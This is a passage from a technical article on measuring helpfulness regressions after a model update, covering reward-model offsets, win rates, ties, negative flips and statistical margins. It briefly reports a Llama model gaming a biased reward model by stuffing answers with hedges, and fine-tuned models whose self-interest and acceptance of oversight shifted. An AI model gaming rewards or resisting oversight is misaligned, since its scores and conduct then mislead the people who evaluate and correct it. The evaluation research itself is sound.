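| Arena-Hard, first version | 500 prompts | Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | English; selected for difficulty, with much programming |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts | Existing instruction datasets, including prompts written by language models | English; conversation, knowledge and reasoning |
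| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Over 95% from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users share conversations | English; little code, and about 29% multi-turn |
| WildChat | About a million conversations | Users of a free chatbot who agreed to share their logs | Dozens of languages; whatever people asked |

WildChat comes closest to a record of what people type into a chatbot, although users who agree to have their chats recorded in exchange for free access may not be typical. Arena-Hard represents demanding and often technical users, and AlpacaEval represents what researchers in 2023 thought an assistant should handle. Language models wrote some of UltraFeedback's prompts, so those prompts don't represent any users.

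For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts because their annotators were fluent English speakers in the United States, and code prompts because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge them. An update that damaged a model's Spanish or Python could therefore still pass a check on these prompts. They then grouped the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, with extra weight on the most complex prompts. This covers many topics, but a rare topic counts as much as a common one.

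The mix of prompts also affects the average score directly. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports that differences between prompts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Both models must therefore answer the same prompts. If the developer has real user requests and permission to use them, a sample of those is usually the best starting point.

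### Prompts that are too easy

Some properly held-out prompts are still useless for detecting a small change because almost any answer scores near the top. Suppose a pointwise judge gives both models full marks on 300 of the 500 prompts, and the updated model wins only 40% of the other 200. If ties count as half a win, its overall win rate is (80 + 150) / 500, or 46%, so a ten-point deficit from 50% on the harder prompts shrinks to four points overall.

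Ratings can similarly cluster near the top of their scale. The answers in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, and Wang and colleagues concluded that coherence was no longer a challenge for stronger models. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness was 0.50, down from 0.63 in the original HelpSteer, which had weaker answers.

A scalar reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but on easy prompts its preferences may be arbitrary. Malik and colleagues test for this with requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a good reward model should not strongly prefer "red" to "green". If an update makes a model say "green" more often, a poor reward model could record a change in helpfulness where there is none.

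A few easy prompts are still worth including because they reveal severe damage, such as a model answering a request for a letter with one sentence. To select harder prompts, the developer should generate a separate batch of baseline answers rather than use the ones that will later count in the comparison. Some answers score low by chance, so if the same answers were used for both, keeping only the low-scoring prompts would make the baseline's score too low. The updated model would then appear to improve even if its weights had not changed.

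## Turning reward-model outputs into a score

After both models answer the same 500 prompts, a reward model produces 1,000 scores, which the developer has to combine into one result. The obvious method is to average each model's scores and subtract one average from the other. This is sound when both models answered the same prompts, but it can be badly misleading when they didn't. Reward models typically learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so their scores may not be comparable across different prompts.

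### The offset that training leaves open

Take any reward model r and build a second one by adding a prompt offset c(x), which may be different for each prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt,

r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l) = [r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

Both reward models therefore have the same Bradley–Terry loss on any set of comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of more than two responses. The probability of a ranking is a product of fractions, and e^c(x) is a factor of each numerator and of every term in each denominator, so it cancels.

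One reward model could therefore score all answers about eggs near 5 and all answers about spreadsheets near −3, while another did the opposite, and both would predict people's choices equally well.

Some training methods do fix the offset. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. They needed this because they combined several reward models, sometimes by taking the median score, which is meaningless if each model has its own offsets. A reward model trained to reproduce absolute ratings, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, has no free offset, since shifting its scores would move them away from the ratings. Comparisons between answers to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines, should also constrain the offsets, because the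 difference between the two rewards then includes c(x) − c(x′).

### Same prompts and different prompts

Let bᵢ be the baseline's score on prompt xᵢ and uᵢ the updated model's score on the same prompt. With offsets included, the average change over n prompts is

(1/n) Σ [(uᵢ + c(xᵢ)) − (bᵢ + c(xᵢ))] = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ).

The offsets cancel prompt by prompt, so the developer never needs to know them. If the baseline answered prompt set A and the updated model answered prompt set B, the difference between the averages is instead

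(mean of u over B − mean of b over A) + (mean of c over B − mean of c over A).

The second bracket has nothing to do with either model. It shrinks as the sets grow if both are random samples from the same source, but not if they contain different kinds of request.

Suppose the developer of the uncertain assistant reuses a baseline average from last spring, when 70% of the prompts were about emails and 30% about spreadsheets. The reward model adds 0.5 to every answer about emails and subtracts 0.5 from every answer about spreadsheets, so the offsets raised the baseline average by 0.2. The new prompts are split evenly, so the offsets cancel. The updated model will appear to have lost 0.2 points, twice the 0.10 reward-model drop in the running example, even if the update changed nothing.

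The two models' prompt sets can also end up different by accident. If the updated model exceeds the length limit on 20 prompts and a script drops those answers, it must also drop the baseline's answers to the same prompts. The developer should still count the 20 failures, since an unfinished answer has not helped the user. In a conversation with several turns, the "prompt" includes everything said so far. If each model writes its own earlier replies, the two final answers respond to different prompts and the offsets may not cancel. Giving both models the same scripted history avoids this.

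Conversation history can greatly affect reward-model scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 14 reward models to score the final answers from 163 multi-turn conversations, first with the full history and then with only the last user message. The scores changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average, depending on the reward model.

### How far scores shift between prompts

The algebra shows that offsets can exist, but not how large they are in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether scores are comparable across prompts. They split 356 single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2, whose answers people had already rated, at the median prompt length. All 14 reward models gave lower average scores to answers to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, and for 12 of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The human ratings differed by only 0.05, and the interval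 included zero.

A developer who tested the baseline on short prompts and the updated model on long ones could therefore see the score fall by a third of a standard deviation, a drop that human raters would not confirm. The effect also occurs without Bradley–Terry training, since three open LLM judges, which rated each answer separately, scored the longer half 0.25 to 0.28 lower.

These gaps are only partly offsets, though. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and rescored the answers, most of the scorers still scored the answers from the longer half lower, so something in the answers themselves must account for part of the gap. The human figure is also uncertain enough that the real difference could be as large as 0.19.

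A second test was closer to a leaderboard. Five small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) answered all 356 prompts, and the researchers then ranked them by average score as if each had answered only a subset, such as the longer prompts or one group of topics. They tried twenty ways of assigning subsets to models. For four of the twelve reward models, the ranking always matched the one based on all prompts, while for another four it differed in at least half of the trials. The versions of a model before and after a small update will usually be closer in quality than these five models were, so their ranking should be easier to reverse.

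### Why ranking accuracy does not solve the problem

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench. Each item compares answers to a single prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the accuracy. A reward model could therefore have perfect accuracy and still be useless for comparing scores across prompts.

Poolwise, a protocol proposed by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, directly tests whether scores are comparable across prompts. It pools the answers to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores and averages their human ratings. Developers select answers this way when they filter training data. Unlike ranking accuracy, the result depends on the offsets, because an offset moves all answers to a prompt up or down in the pool together.

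The researchers used the protocol to compare three ways of training a reward model on the original HelpSteer ratings. In all three, the reward model learned how the four answers to a prompt differed. In the first it also learned the prompt's average rating, in the second it learned another prompt's average instead, and in the third the loss ignored the average. They trained each version five times at two sizes and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

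At the larger size, the reward model that ignored averages ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the one trained on the correct averages. But the answers it selected from the pool were on average 0.118 points less helpful on the 0-to-4 scale. The smaller models showed the same pattern. So the most accurate reward model within prompts was not the best across prompts, although the accuracy gap was small.

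When comparing a model before and after an update on identical prompts, accuracy within prompts matters more than accuracy across them. Landesberg uses an LLM judge to show that an overall correlation can hide weak accuracy within prompts. GPT-5's scores for answers to 5,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but this fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to have good answers, as 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts.

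### What subtracting the prompt average throws away

If offsets make scores hard to compare, it seems natural to estimate and subtract them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with six reward models and 378 HelpSteer prompts. For each prompt, they generated twelve extra answers with two small language models, scored them, and subtracted their average score from the score of each original answer. This doesn't change the ranking of the original answers within each prompt.

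Subtracting the prompt averages made the selection worse for all six reward models. With raw scores, the selected answers had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction lowered this average by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It changed 23% to 50% of the selected answers, and the new answers had lower ratings than those they replaced. The selected answers also became worse for all six models on IFEval prompts. Two LLM judges from the Claude family showed similar losses on HelpSteer, of 0.10 and 0.22 points.

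The likely reason is that some prompts have better answers than others, and raw scores partly reflect this. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the average score from a reward model correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced the prompts with a generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores seem to have reflected how well the answers suited their prompts. A difference between two prompts' scores therefore mixes real quality with an arbitrary offset, and subtracting the average removes both.

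Comparing two models on the same prompts also removes both, since it subtracts the baseline's score on each prompt. Losing the quality that both answers share is fine here, because the developer wants to know what changed. It would be a problem if the developer wanted to find the requests on which the assistant is weakest. Raw averages for each type of request can hint at this, but human ratings of a few answers of each type would be much safer evidence.

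### Four ways to summarise the change

After matching the prompts, the developer still has to choose a scoring formula. The five invented prompts below are far too few to establish anything, but they show how much the score depends on the formula.

| Prompt | Baseline's score | Updated model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
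| 4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | +2.5 |
| Average | 1.60 | 1.98 | +0.38 |

The mean reward difference is a gain of 0.38, but the win rate is 1/5, or 20%, which looks like a clear loss. Both correctly summarize the same ten numbers. Prompt 5 has a large effect on the mean because its score changed so much, while the win rate counts every prompt equally, however much its score changed. Without prompt 5, the mean would be a loss of 0.15.

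A third option divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the baseline's scores, which is 0.96 here, and gives a gain of 0.40 standard deviations. A fourth compares the share of answers above some threshold t:

change in share = (number of uᵢ > t)/n − (number of bᵢ > t)/n.

With a threshold of 1.75, the share of good answers rises from 40% to 60%. With a threshold of 1.9 it stays at 40%, and with a threshold of 0.9 it falls from 80% to 60%. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore make the same update look like an improvement, no change or a decline.

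A reward model's scale is partly arbitrary, so a good summary should not depend on it. The table shows how three changes to the scores affect each summary, all of which preserve the order of answers within every prompt. The last column covers any increasing function of the score, such as one that compresses large values.

| Summary | Adding prompt offsets | Multiplying all scores by 10 | Any order-preserving formula |
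|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | No effect | Ten times larger | Can change sign |
| Difference in baseline standard deviations | Changes size | No effect | Can change sign |
| Win rate | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Share above one fixed threshold | Can change sign | No effect if the threshold is multiplied too | No effect if the threshold is converted too |
| Share above a separate threshold for each prompt | No effect if each threshold shifts too | No effect if the thresholds are multiplied too | No effect if the thresholds are converted too |

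Replacing every score r in the example with −e^(−2r) is enough to produce the change of sign in the first row. All ten scores stay in the same order, but the average now falls after the update, from −0.115 to −0.136. The formula stretches differences between low scores and shrinks differences between high ones, so the big gain on prompt 5 adds little to the average.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a common way to make results from different reward models comparable, and it removes the units. But an offset shared by both scores for a prompt cancels only in the numerator and can still change the standard deviation. Adding 10 to both scores for prompt 1 leaves every difference unchanged but raises the standard deviation of the baseline's scores to 4.23, which shrinks the gain from 0.40 to 0.09.

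On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores lay between prompts, compared with practically none of the variance in human ratings. If the share is 64%, the typical standard deviation among answers to one prompt is √0.36, or 0.6, of the overall standard deviation. A change of 0.10 overall standard deviations is then 0.17 within-prompt standard deviations. If the share is 34%, it is 0.12. A developer who wants a standardised figure should sample several baseline answers to each prompt and divide the change in score by the within-prompt standard deviation.

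Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a simpler adjustment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and rescaled their reference reward model's scores to a variance of 1. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the offsets between prompts in place.

### What a point of reward is worth

If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first, so the mean difference is an average of log-odds. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) links average reward to win rate in this way, and notes that real preferences need not follow the formula.

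In the example, the formula gives the updated model a 45% chance of being preferred on each of the first two prompts, 48% on each of the next two and 92% on the last. The average is 55%. This estimate treats a deficit of 0.1 as almost a coin toss, which seems more reasonable than counting it as a full loss. But the estimate depends on the reward model's scores having the right scale. If they were all ten times larger, it would be 36%.

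Log-odds also exaggerate improvements to answers that are already good. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers that people would prefer to a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few users would notice the difference, yet it adds 2.3 points of reward, as much as going from a 50% chance of being preferred to 91%. A few such improvements can raise the average score even when most answers get slightly worse.

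They addressed this by defining a good answer separately for each prompt. For each one, they sampled 64 answers from the model before training and estimated the score that 85% of such answers fall below. One of their measures of helpfulness was how often the trained model's answer beat that score. Offsets cancel because they shift the answer's score and the threshold by the same amount. By construction, an unchanged model would pass about 15% of the time, so the trained model's pass rate should be compared with 15%, not 50%. The method requires considerable extra sampling, since 500 prompts would need 32,000 more answers from the baseline.

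Even after offsets cancel, a point of reward may mean different things on different prompts. In *InfAlign* (2024), a reward model scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts. The relation between an answer's score and its rank among the 100 was uneven and varied from prompt to prompt. A gain of half a point might therefore move an answer past many baseline answers on one prompt and hardly any on another.

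Ranks avoid this problem. The developer can replace each of the updated model's scores with the share of baseline answers to the same prompt that it beats. The average of these shares is the win rate against a randomly drawn baseline answer, and it is more stable than a win rate based on a single baseline answer per prompt.

The choice between average reward and win rate often makes little difference. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked both on held-out chatbot prompts while training a model to be preferred, and both rose clearly. They are more likely to disagree when an update has a large effect on a few prompts and a small effect on the rest, which can happen after training on a narrow topic. It is worth reporting both and, when they disagree, reading the answers with the largest differences in reward. In the example, this would help the developer check whether the answer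 to prompt 5 is really that much better or the reward model made a mistake.

### Oversensitivity

The win rate has its own weakness because it counts even a difference of 0.001 as a win. This matters for requests with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive if it assigns different scores to such answers.

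One of their examples is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. A Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8, so a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one. If an update made a model more likely to answer with Farah than with Djokovic, this reward model's scores would show a large loss of helpfulness.

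To measure the problem, Viswanathan and colleagues count two answers as tied if their scores differ by at most ε. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers count as tied. They tested four popular reward models on the part of RewardBench 2 whose questions have several right answers, and set ε to 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. Discriminative ability was between 93% and 99%, but specificity was only 35% to 45%. The specificity figures may be slightly too low, because the test assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally bad.

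High accuracy and oversensitivity can easily coexist. Suppose true quality comes in whole steps, and a reward model adds an error of up to half a step in either direction, with all errors equally likely. A better answer then always scores higher, so accuracy on unequal pairs is perfect, yet two equally good answers never tie. With a band of ties ε steps wide, where ε is between 0 and 1,

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2 and specificity = ε(2 − ε),

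for answers that are one step apart. A band of 0.3 steps catches 95.5% of the real differences and ties 51% of the equal pairs. Widening it to two thirds of a step raises the second figure to 89% but lowers the first to 78%.

### Counting small differences as ties

In a before-and-after check, a band of ties changes the win rate to

win rate = (number of dᵢ > ε + ½ × number of |dᵢ| ≤ ε) / n,

where dᵢ = uᵢ − bᵢ. The five-prompt example shows how strongly the result can depend on the band. Without one, the win rate is 20%. With ε = 0.15, prompts 3 and 4 become ties and it rises to 40%. With ε = 0.25, the first four prompts are all ties and it reaches 60%.

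Whether the band should matter in a larger test depends on whether the reward model's oversensitivity is random or favours one model. Suppose the two models' answers are equally good on 400 of 500 prompts, and the updated model wins only 30 of the other 100. If the reward model's preferences among equally good answers are random, the updated model will win about 200 of the 400, giving it 230 wins in total, or 46%. Treating all 400 as ties also gives 46%, with less random variation. But if the reward model slightly favours the updated model's style and gives it 240 of the 400, its win rate rises to 54%, and it wrongly appears to be the better model. A band wide enough to cover the stylistic bonus would bring the win rate back to 46%.

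The uncertain assistant could well benefit from such a bonus. Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately trained a reward model on data in which 80% of the pairs contained a correct answer and an incorrect one. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, but only one used hedging words such as "possibly". When they trained a Llama model to raise this reward, it first got better at the tasks and then worse, and it filled its answers with hedges. Asked a riddle, it eventually put "possibly" in sentence after sentence. Grouping similar scores before training reduced the hedging and preserved more task performance.

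Their grouping method estimates how uncertain each score is by scoring the answer four times, each time with a random 2% of the network's units switched off. It then groups answers whose scores probably lie within a set distance of one another. They used 13 handwritten prompts to choose that distance, which was 10 points for the Skywork models, 5 for a third model and 0.08 for a fourth. A distance that suits one reward model therefore may not suit another. If the scores are rescaled but the distance is not, a win rate that counts scores within that distance as ties will also change, while a plain win rate will not.

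For one Skywork model, the grouping raised specificity from 42% to 53% but lowered discriminative ability by about two points. For GRM, it raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. A developer looking for a slight loss of helpfulness could miss it if the grouping discards many real differences, so it seems wise to keep the band narrow and set its width before scoring the updated model.

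One way to choose the smallest score gap that counts is to reword each prompt without changing its meaning, rescore two baseline answers to it, and measure how much the gap between their scores changes. Gaps smaller than that change are too unreliable to count. For seven reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that rewording the prompt changed an answer's score by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, although some of that change would affect both answers equally and leave the gap between them the same.

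Reports should give the number of ties next to the win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, 235 wins and 265 losses over 500 prompts give a win rate of 47%, and so do 10 wins, 40 losses and 450 ties. In the second case, the developer has only 40 losing answers to read and a much better chance of finding out what the update broke.

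## Average change, losses on single prompts and statistical uncertainty

An update can make many answers worse without changing the average score. In the invented results below, an LLM judge compares the uncertain assistant with its baseline on 500 everyday prompts.

| Prompts | Better | Tied | Worse | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 emails and messages | 60 | 120 | 20 | 60% |
| 150 spreadsheet formulas | 30 | 90 | 30 | 50% |
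| 150 factual questions | 10 | 90 | 50 | 37% |
| All 500 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 50% |

A developer might want to claim that the average did not fall, that answers got no worse in any group of prompts, or that they got no worse on any single prompt. The third claim implies the other two, but the reverse doesn't follow. These results fit only the claim about the average. Answers to factual questions got clearly worse, but better emails made up for them, and even among the emails, 20 answers got worse.

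Average scores can also hide changes in real model updates. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned small models on harmful advice and tested seven kinds of behaviour. In a preliminary run, the models' self-interest and acceptance of human oversight changed, but the overall score did not.

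### Negative flips

A negative flip is a prompt that the baseline handled well and the updated model handles badly. On questions with an answer key, that means a correct answer becomes wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Over n questions,

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / n,

so a small change can come from a few flips or from many that cancel out.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive versions of open models for the same tasks. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%. The old model was right and the new one wrong on 10.27% of all questions (negative flips), so the reverse must have happened on 10.44%. The researchers then trained the new model further to imitate the old one wherever the new model predicted a token wrongly. This cut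 negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. They divided negative flips by the number of questions the old model had answered correctly, which gives a higher rate than dividing by all questions. Some of their results are:

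| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Qwen's 365 negative flips are 12.2% of the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. If every question had ten options, luck would account for 3.7 of those 12.2 percentage points under the guessing formula from Harmon and colleagues.

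Sheng and Lu also tried to predict negative flips. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, adding a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differed helped more often. No signal was best on every task, so a developer can't safely test only the prompts that seem most at risk.

### Flips in continuous scores

Reward-model scores rarely tie, so counting negative flips requires a threshold for how far a score must fall. If every fall counted, about half of all prompts would be negative flips even if the model had not changed. Echterhoff and colleagues scored dialogue summaries by word overlap with a reference summary and found that 48.96% scored lower after the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, although the average rose slightly, from 32.06 to 32.28. They therefore also measured the average size of the gains and losses.

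Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, count a negative flip only if

r(x, baseline's answer) − r(x, updated model's answer) > ε,

where ε is a small positive number. A flip defined this way shows a drop in score without showing that the baseline's answer was good.

Researchers trained Mistral 7B on preferred answers from UltraFeedback, then trained it further with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model scored the updated model's answer more than 0.1 higher on 50.2% of prompts and more than 0.1 lower on 37.7%, with smaller changes treated as ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of about 56%, which suggests an improvement even though more than a third of the answers scored lower. GPT-4 Turbo found fewer differences, judging the updated model's answer better on 32.2% of prompts and worse on 26.5%.

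FlipGuard is a training method that pulls the model back towards the baseline only on prompts where a flip occurs. It reduced negative flips, as judged by the reward model, to 33.6% and raised wins to 54.3%.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish update regression, which is worse answers on the same task that the update was meant to improve, from the alignment tax, which is losses on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. In one example of update regression, preference training made a model evade a question about the toughest questions in the world, which it had previously answered with a list. PPO training also caused an alignment tax in maths, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 39.87% to 34.57%, even though the average over six academic benchmarks rose from 60.47% to 60.70%.

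A general helpfulness check can pick up losses on the type of request used in training as well as losses on other requests, since everyday prompts may include both. Labelling the prompts of the trained type helps separate the two kinds of loss.

### Comparing the baseline with itself

Some answers flip between good and bad without any update, because a model that samples its answers can give a different one each time. Suppose the baseline has an 80% chance of answering each of the 500 prompts well. If it answers them all twice, about 0.8 × 0.2 × 500 = 80 prompts will have a good first answer and a bad second one. A developer who mistook the second batch for an updated model's answers would conclude that the update had made about 20% of the good answers bad.

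The developer should therefore have the baseline model answer every prompt again under the same settings, and grade those answers too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 220 prompts, with an LLM judge rating each answer from 1 to 7. The average difference between the two batches was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08, but the differences on single prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. Part of that spread comes from the judge, whose ratings can vary from run to run. The model's answers vary too. On 40 hard maths and programming tasks checked by a program, its two attempts had the same outcome only 31 times.

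Both batches come from the same model, so they are interchangeable and the expected average difference between them is zero, even if the grader is biased. A clear difference therefore points to a mistake in the procedure, such as a different length limit for one batch.

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully stop a model's answers from varying between runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that rounding errors can still change the answers, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. A test at temperature zero also uses a setting that users may never encounter.

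If the updated model produces 95 negative flips and the self-comparison produces 80, the update accounts for about 15 extra flips, though the counts are not enough to identify which prompts these are. The self-comparison can also help set ε, for example at the drop in score that only 5% of prompts exceed when the model has not changed.

Finding the affected prompts requires several answers to each one. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each question from each model and called a change reliable if sampling noise was unlikely to produce one that large. After the Llama update, a single answer at temperature zero switched between correct and wrong on 329 questions, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change in the ten samples. Single answers also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes. Even ten answers leave some doubt, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many reliable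 losses as the 254 Cacioli counted for Qwen.

Comparing a model with its best past result on each prompt makes random flips look even more like forgetting. The best result is partly luck, so later results tend to be lower even if the true success rate has not fallen. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) addresses this by randomly splitting 160 answers per prompt into two halves, which avoids using the same lucky answers both to find the peak and to measure the loss.

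The same problem may affect *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026). During reinforcement learning, a Qwen model's accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of questions it had once solved but now failed kept rising. Some of that rise may be real forgetting, but some may occur because the set of questions solved at least once grows with repeated attempts.

### The standard error of the average change

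Let dᵢ be the updated model's score on prompt i minus the baseline's, and d̄ the average of these differences over n prompts. If the prompts are independent random draws from the requests of interest, and each difference has variance σ², the sum of the differences has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so

Var(d̄) = nσ² / n² = σ² / n.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Replacing the unknown σ with s, the standard deviation of the observed differences, gives

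SE = s / √n, with s² = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1).

The 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. If n is 500 and s equals one standard deviation of the baseline's scores, the standard error is 0.045 and the interval is about ±0.09 baseline standard deviations. If one baseline standard deviation in the running example equals one reward point, the measured drop of 0.10 has an interval from −0.19 to −0.01. The reward probably fell, but the loss could be negligible or almost twice the measured size.

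Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. The variance of the differences is

s² = Var(u) + Var(b) − 2Cov(u, b),

where u and b are the two models' scores. Both models tend to do well on the same prompts, so the covariance is usually positive. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, s is 1. With separate prompt sets, the covariance term disappears and the interval widens to ±0.12.

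The same method works for win rates if a loss counts as 0, a tie as ½ and a win as 1. For the three graders in the running example it gives:

| Grader | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 46% | 41.6% to 50.4% |
| Pointwise LLM judge | 49% | 46.2% to 51.8% |
| Pairwise LLM judge | 47% | 43.0% to 51.0% |

All three intervals include 50%. The graders also scored the same answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

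For answers scored as correct or incorrect, Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two models' results differ. It gives the probability of at least the observed number of losses if gains and losses were equally likely. For the pairwise judge's 220 losses and 190 wins, that probability is about 8%, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a decline.

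The standard error formula fails if the prompts are not independent. Suppose the 500 prompts are really 100 requests, each worded in five ways, and the update affects every wording of a request equally. The developer then has only 100 independent differences, and the interval is about ±0.20. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, this adjustment tripled the standard error.

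Sampling several answers per prompt can narrow the interval. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance due to the choice of prompts from the variance due to random answers. With K answers from each model to each prompt,

SE = √((V_prompts + V_answers / K) / n).

Wang found that in paired comparisons V_answers, the variance between answers to the same prompt, is typically the larger part of the total variance. If it makes up three quarters of a total variance of 1, collecting four answers per prompt instead of one on 500 prompts narrows the interval from ±0.09 to ±0.06. Collecting one answer on each of 2,000 different prompts requires the same number of answers and narrows it to ±0.04, so repeated answers are most useful when good prompts are scarce. Neither method removes a systematic error in the grader, such as a preference for hedged answers.

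### Ruling out a loss

A model may have become worse even if the interval includes zero. With 50 prompts and s = 1, a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss a true loss of 0.2 about 59% of the time. A developer who treats "no significant difference" as a pass is therefore more likely to release a worse model when testing on fewer prompts. Chen and colleagues' rule has this weakness because it rejected only statistically clear declines.

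A better rule is to set a tolerance in advance. The non-inferiority margin m is the smallest loss that the developer would consider unacceptable, and the update passes only if

d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n > −m.

If the true loss is m or more, the chance of passing is at most about 5%. The 90% interval applies here because its lower end is the left side of the inequality. The next table uses a margin of 0.10 and s = 1.

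| Prompts | Measured change | 90% interval | Significant fall? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | −0.23 to 0.23 | no | no |
| 500 | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.03 | yes | no |
| 2,500 | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | yes | yes |
| 2,500 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 | no | yes |

The small test shows no significant fall in helpfulness but still fails, because it could easily have missed a large one. With 2,500 prompts, a fall can be statistically significant and still small enough to accept.

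To plan the test, the developer also needs to choose its power, the probability that a harmless update passes. If there is no true change, d̄ will exceed −0.842 × s/√n with a probability of 80%. Setting this value equal to the lowest passing result, −m + 1.645 × s/√n, gives

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / m)².

With s = 1, ruling out a loss of 0.05 takes about 2,500 prompts, and ruling out a loss of 0.10 takes about 620. These figures assume that the update changed nothing on average. If it caused an average loss of 0.02, ruling out a loss of 0.05 would take about 6,900 prompts.

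Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies the same formula to models compressed to save memory by storing their weights at lower precision. Two compressed versions of a Qwen model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 GSM8K questions, but 9.1% of the answers changed from correct to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to correct. By the formula, showing that the versions differ by less than two points would take 2,730 questions. Reaching 80% power would take nearly 40% more, because ruling out a difference in both directions requires passing two tests. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found no numerical margin set in advance for any of them.

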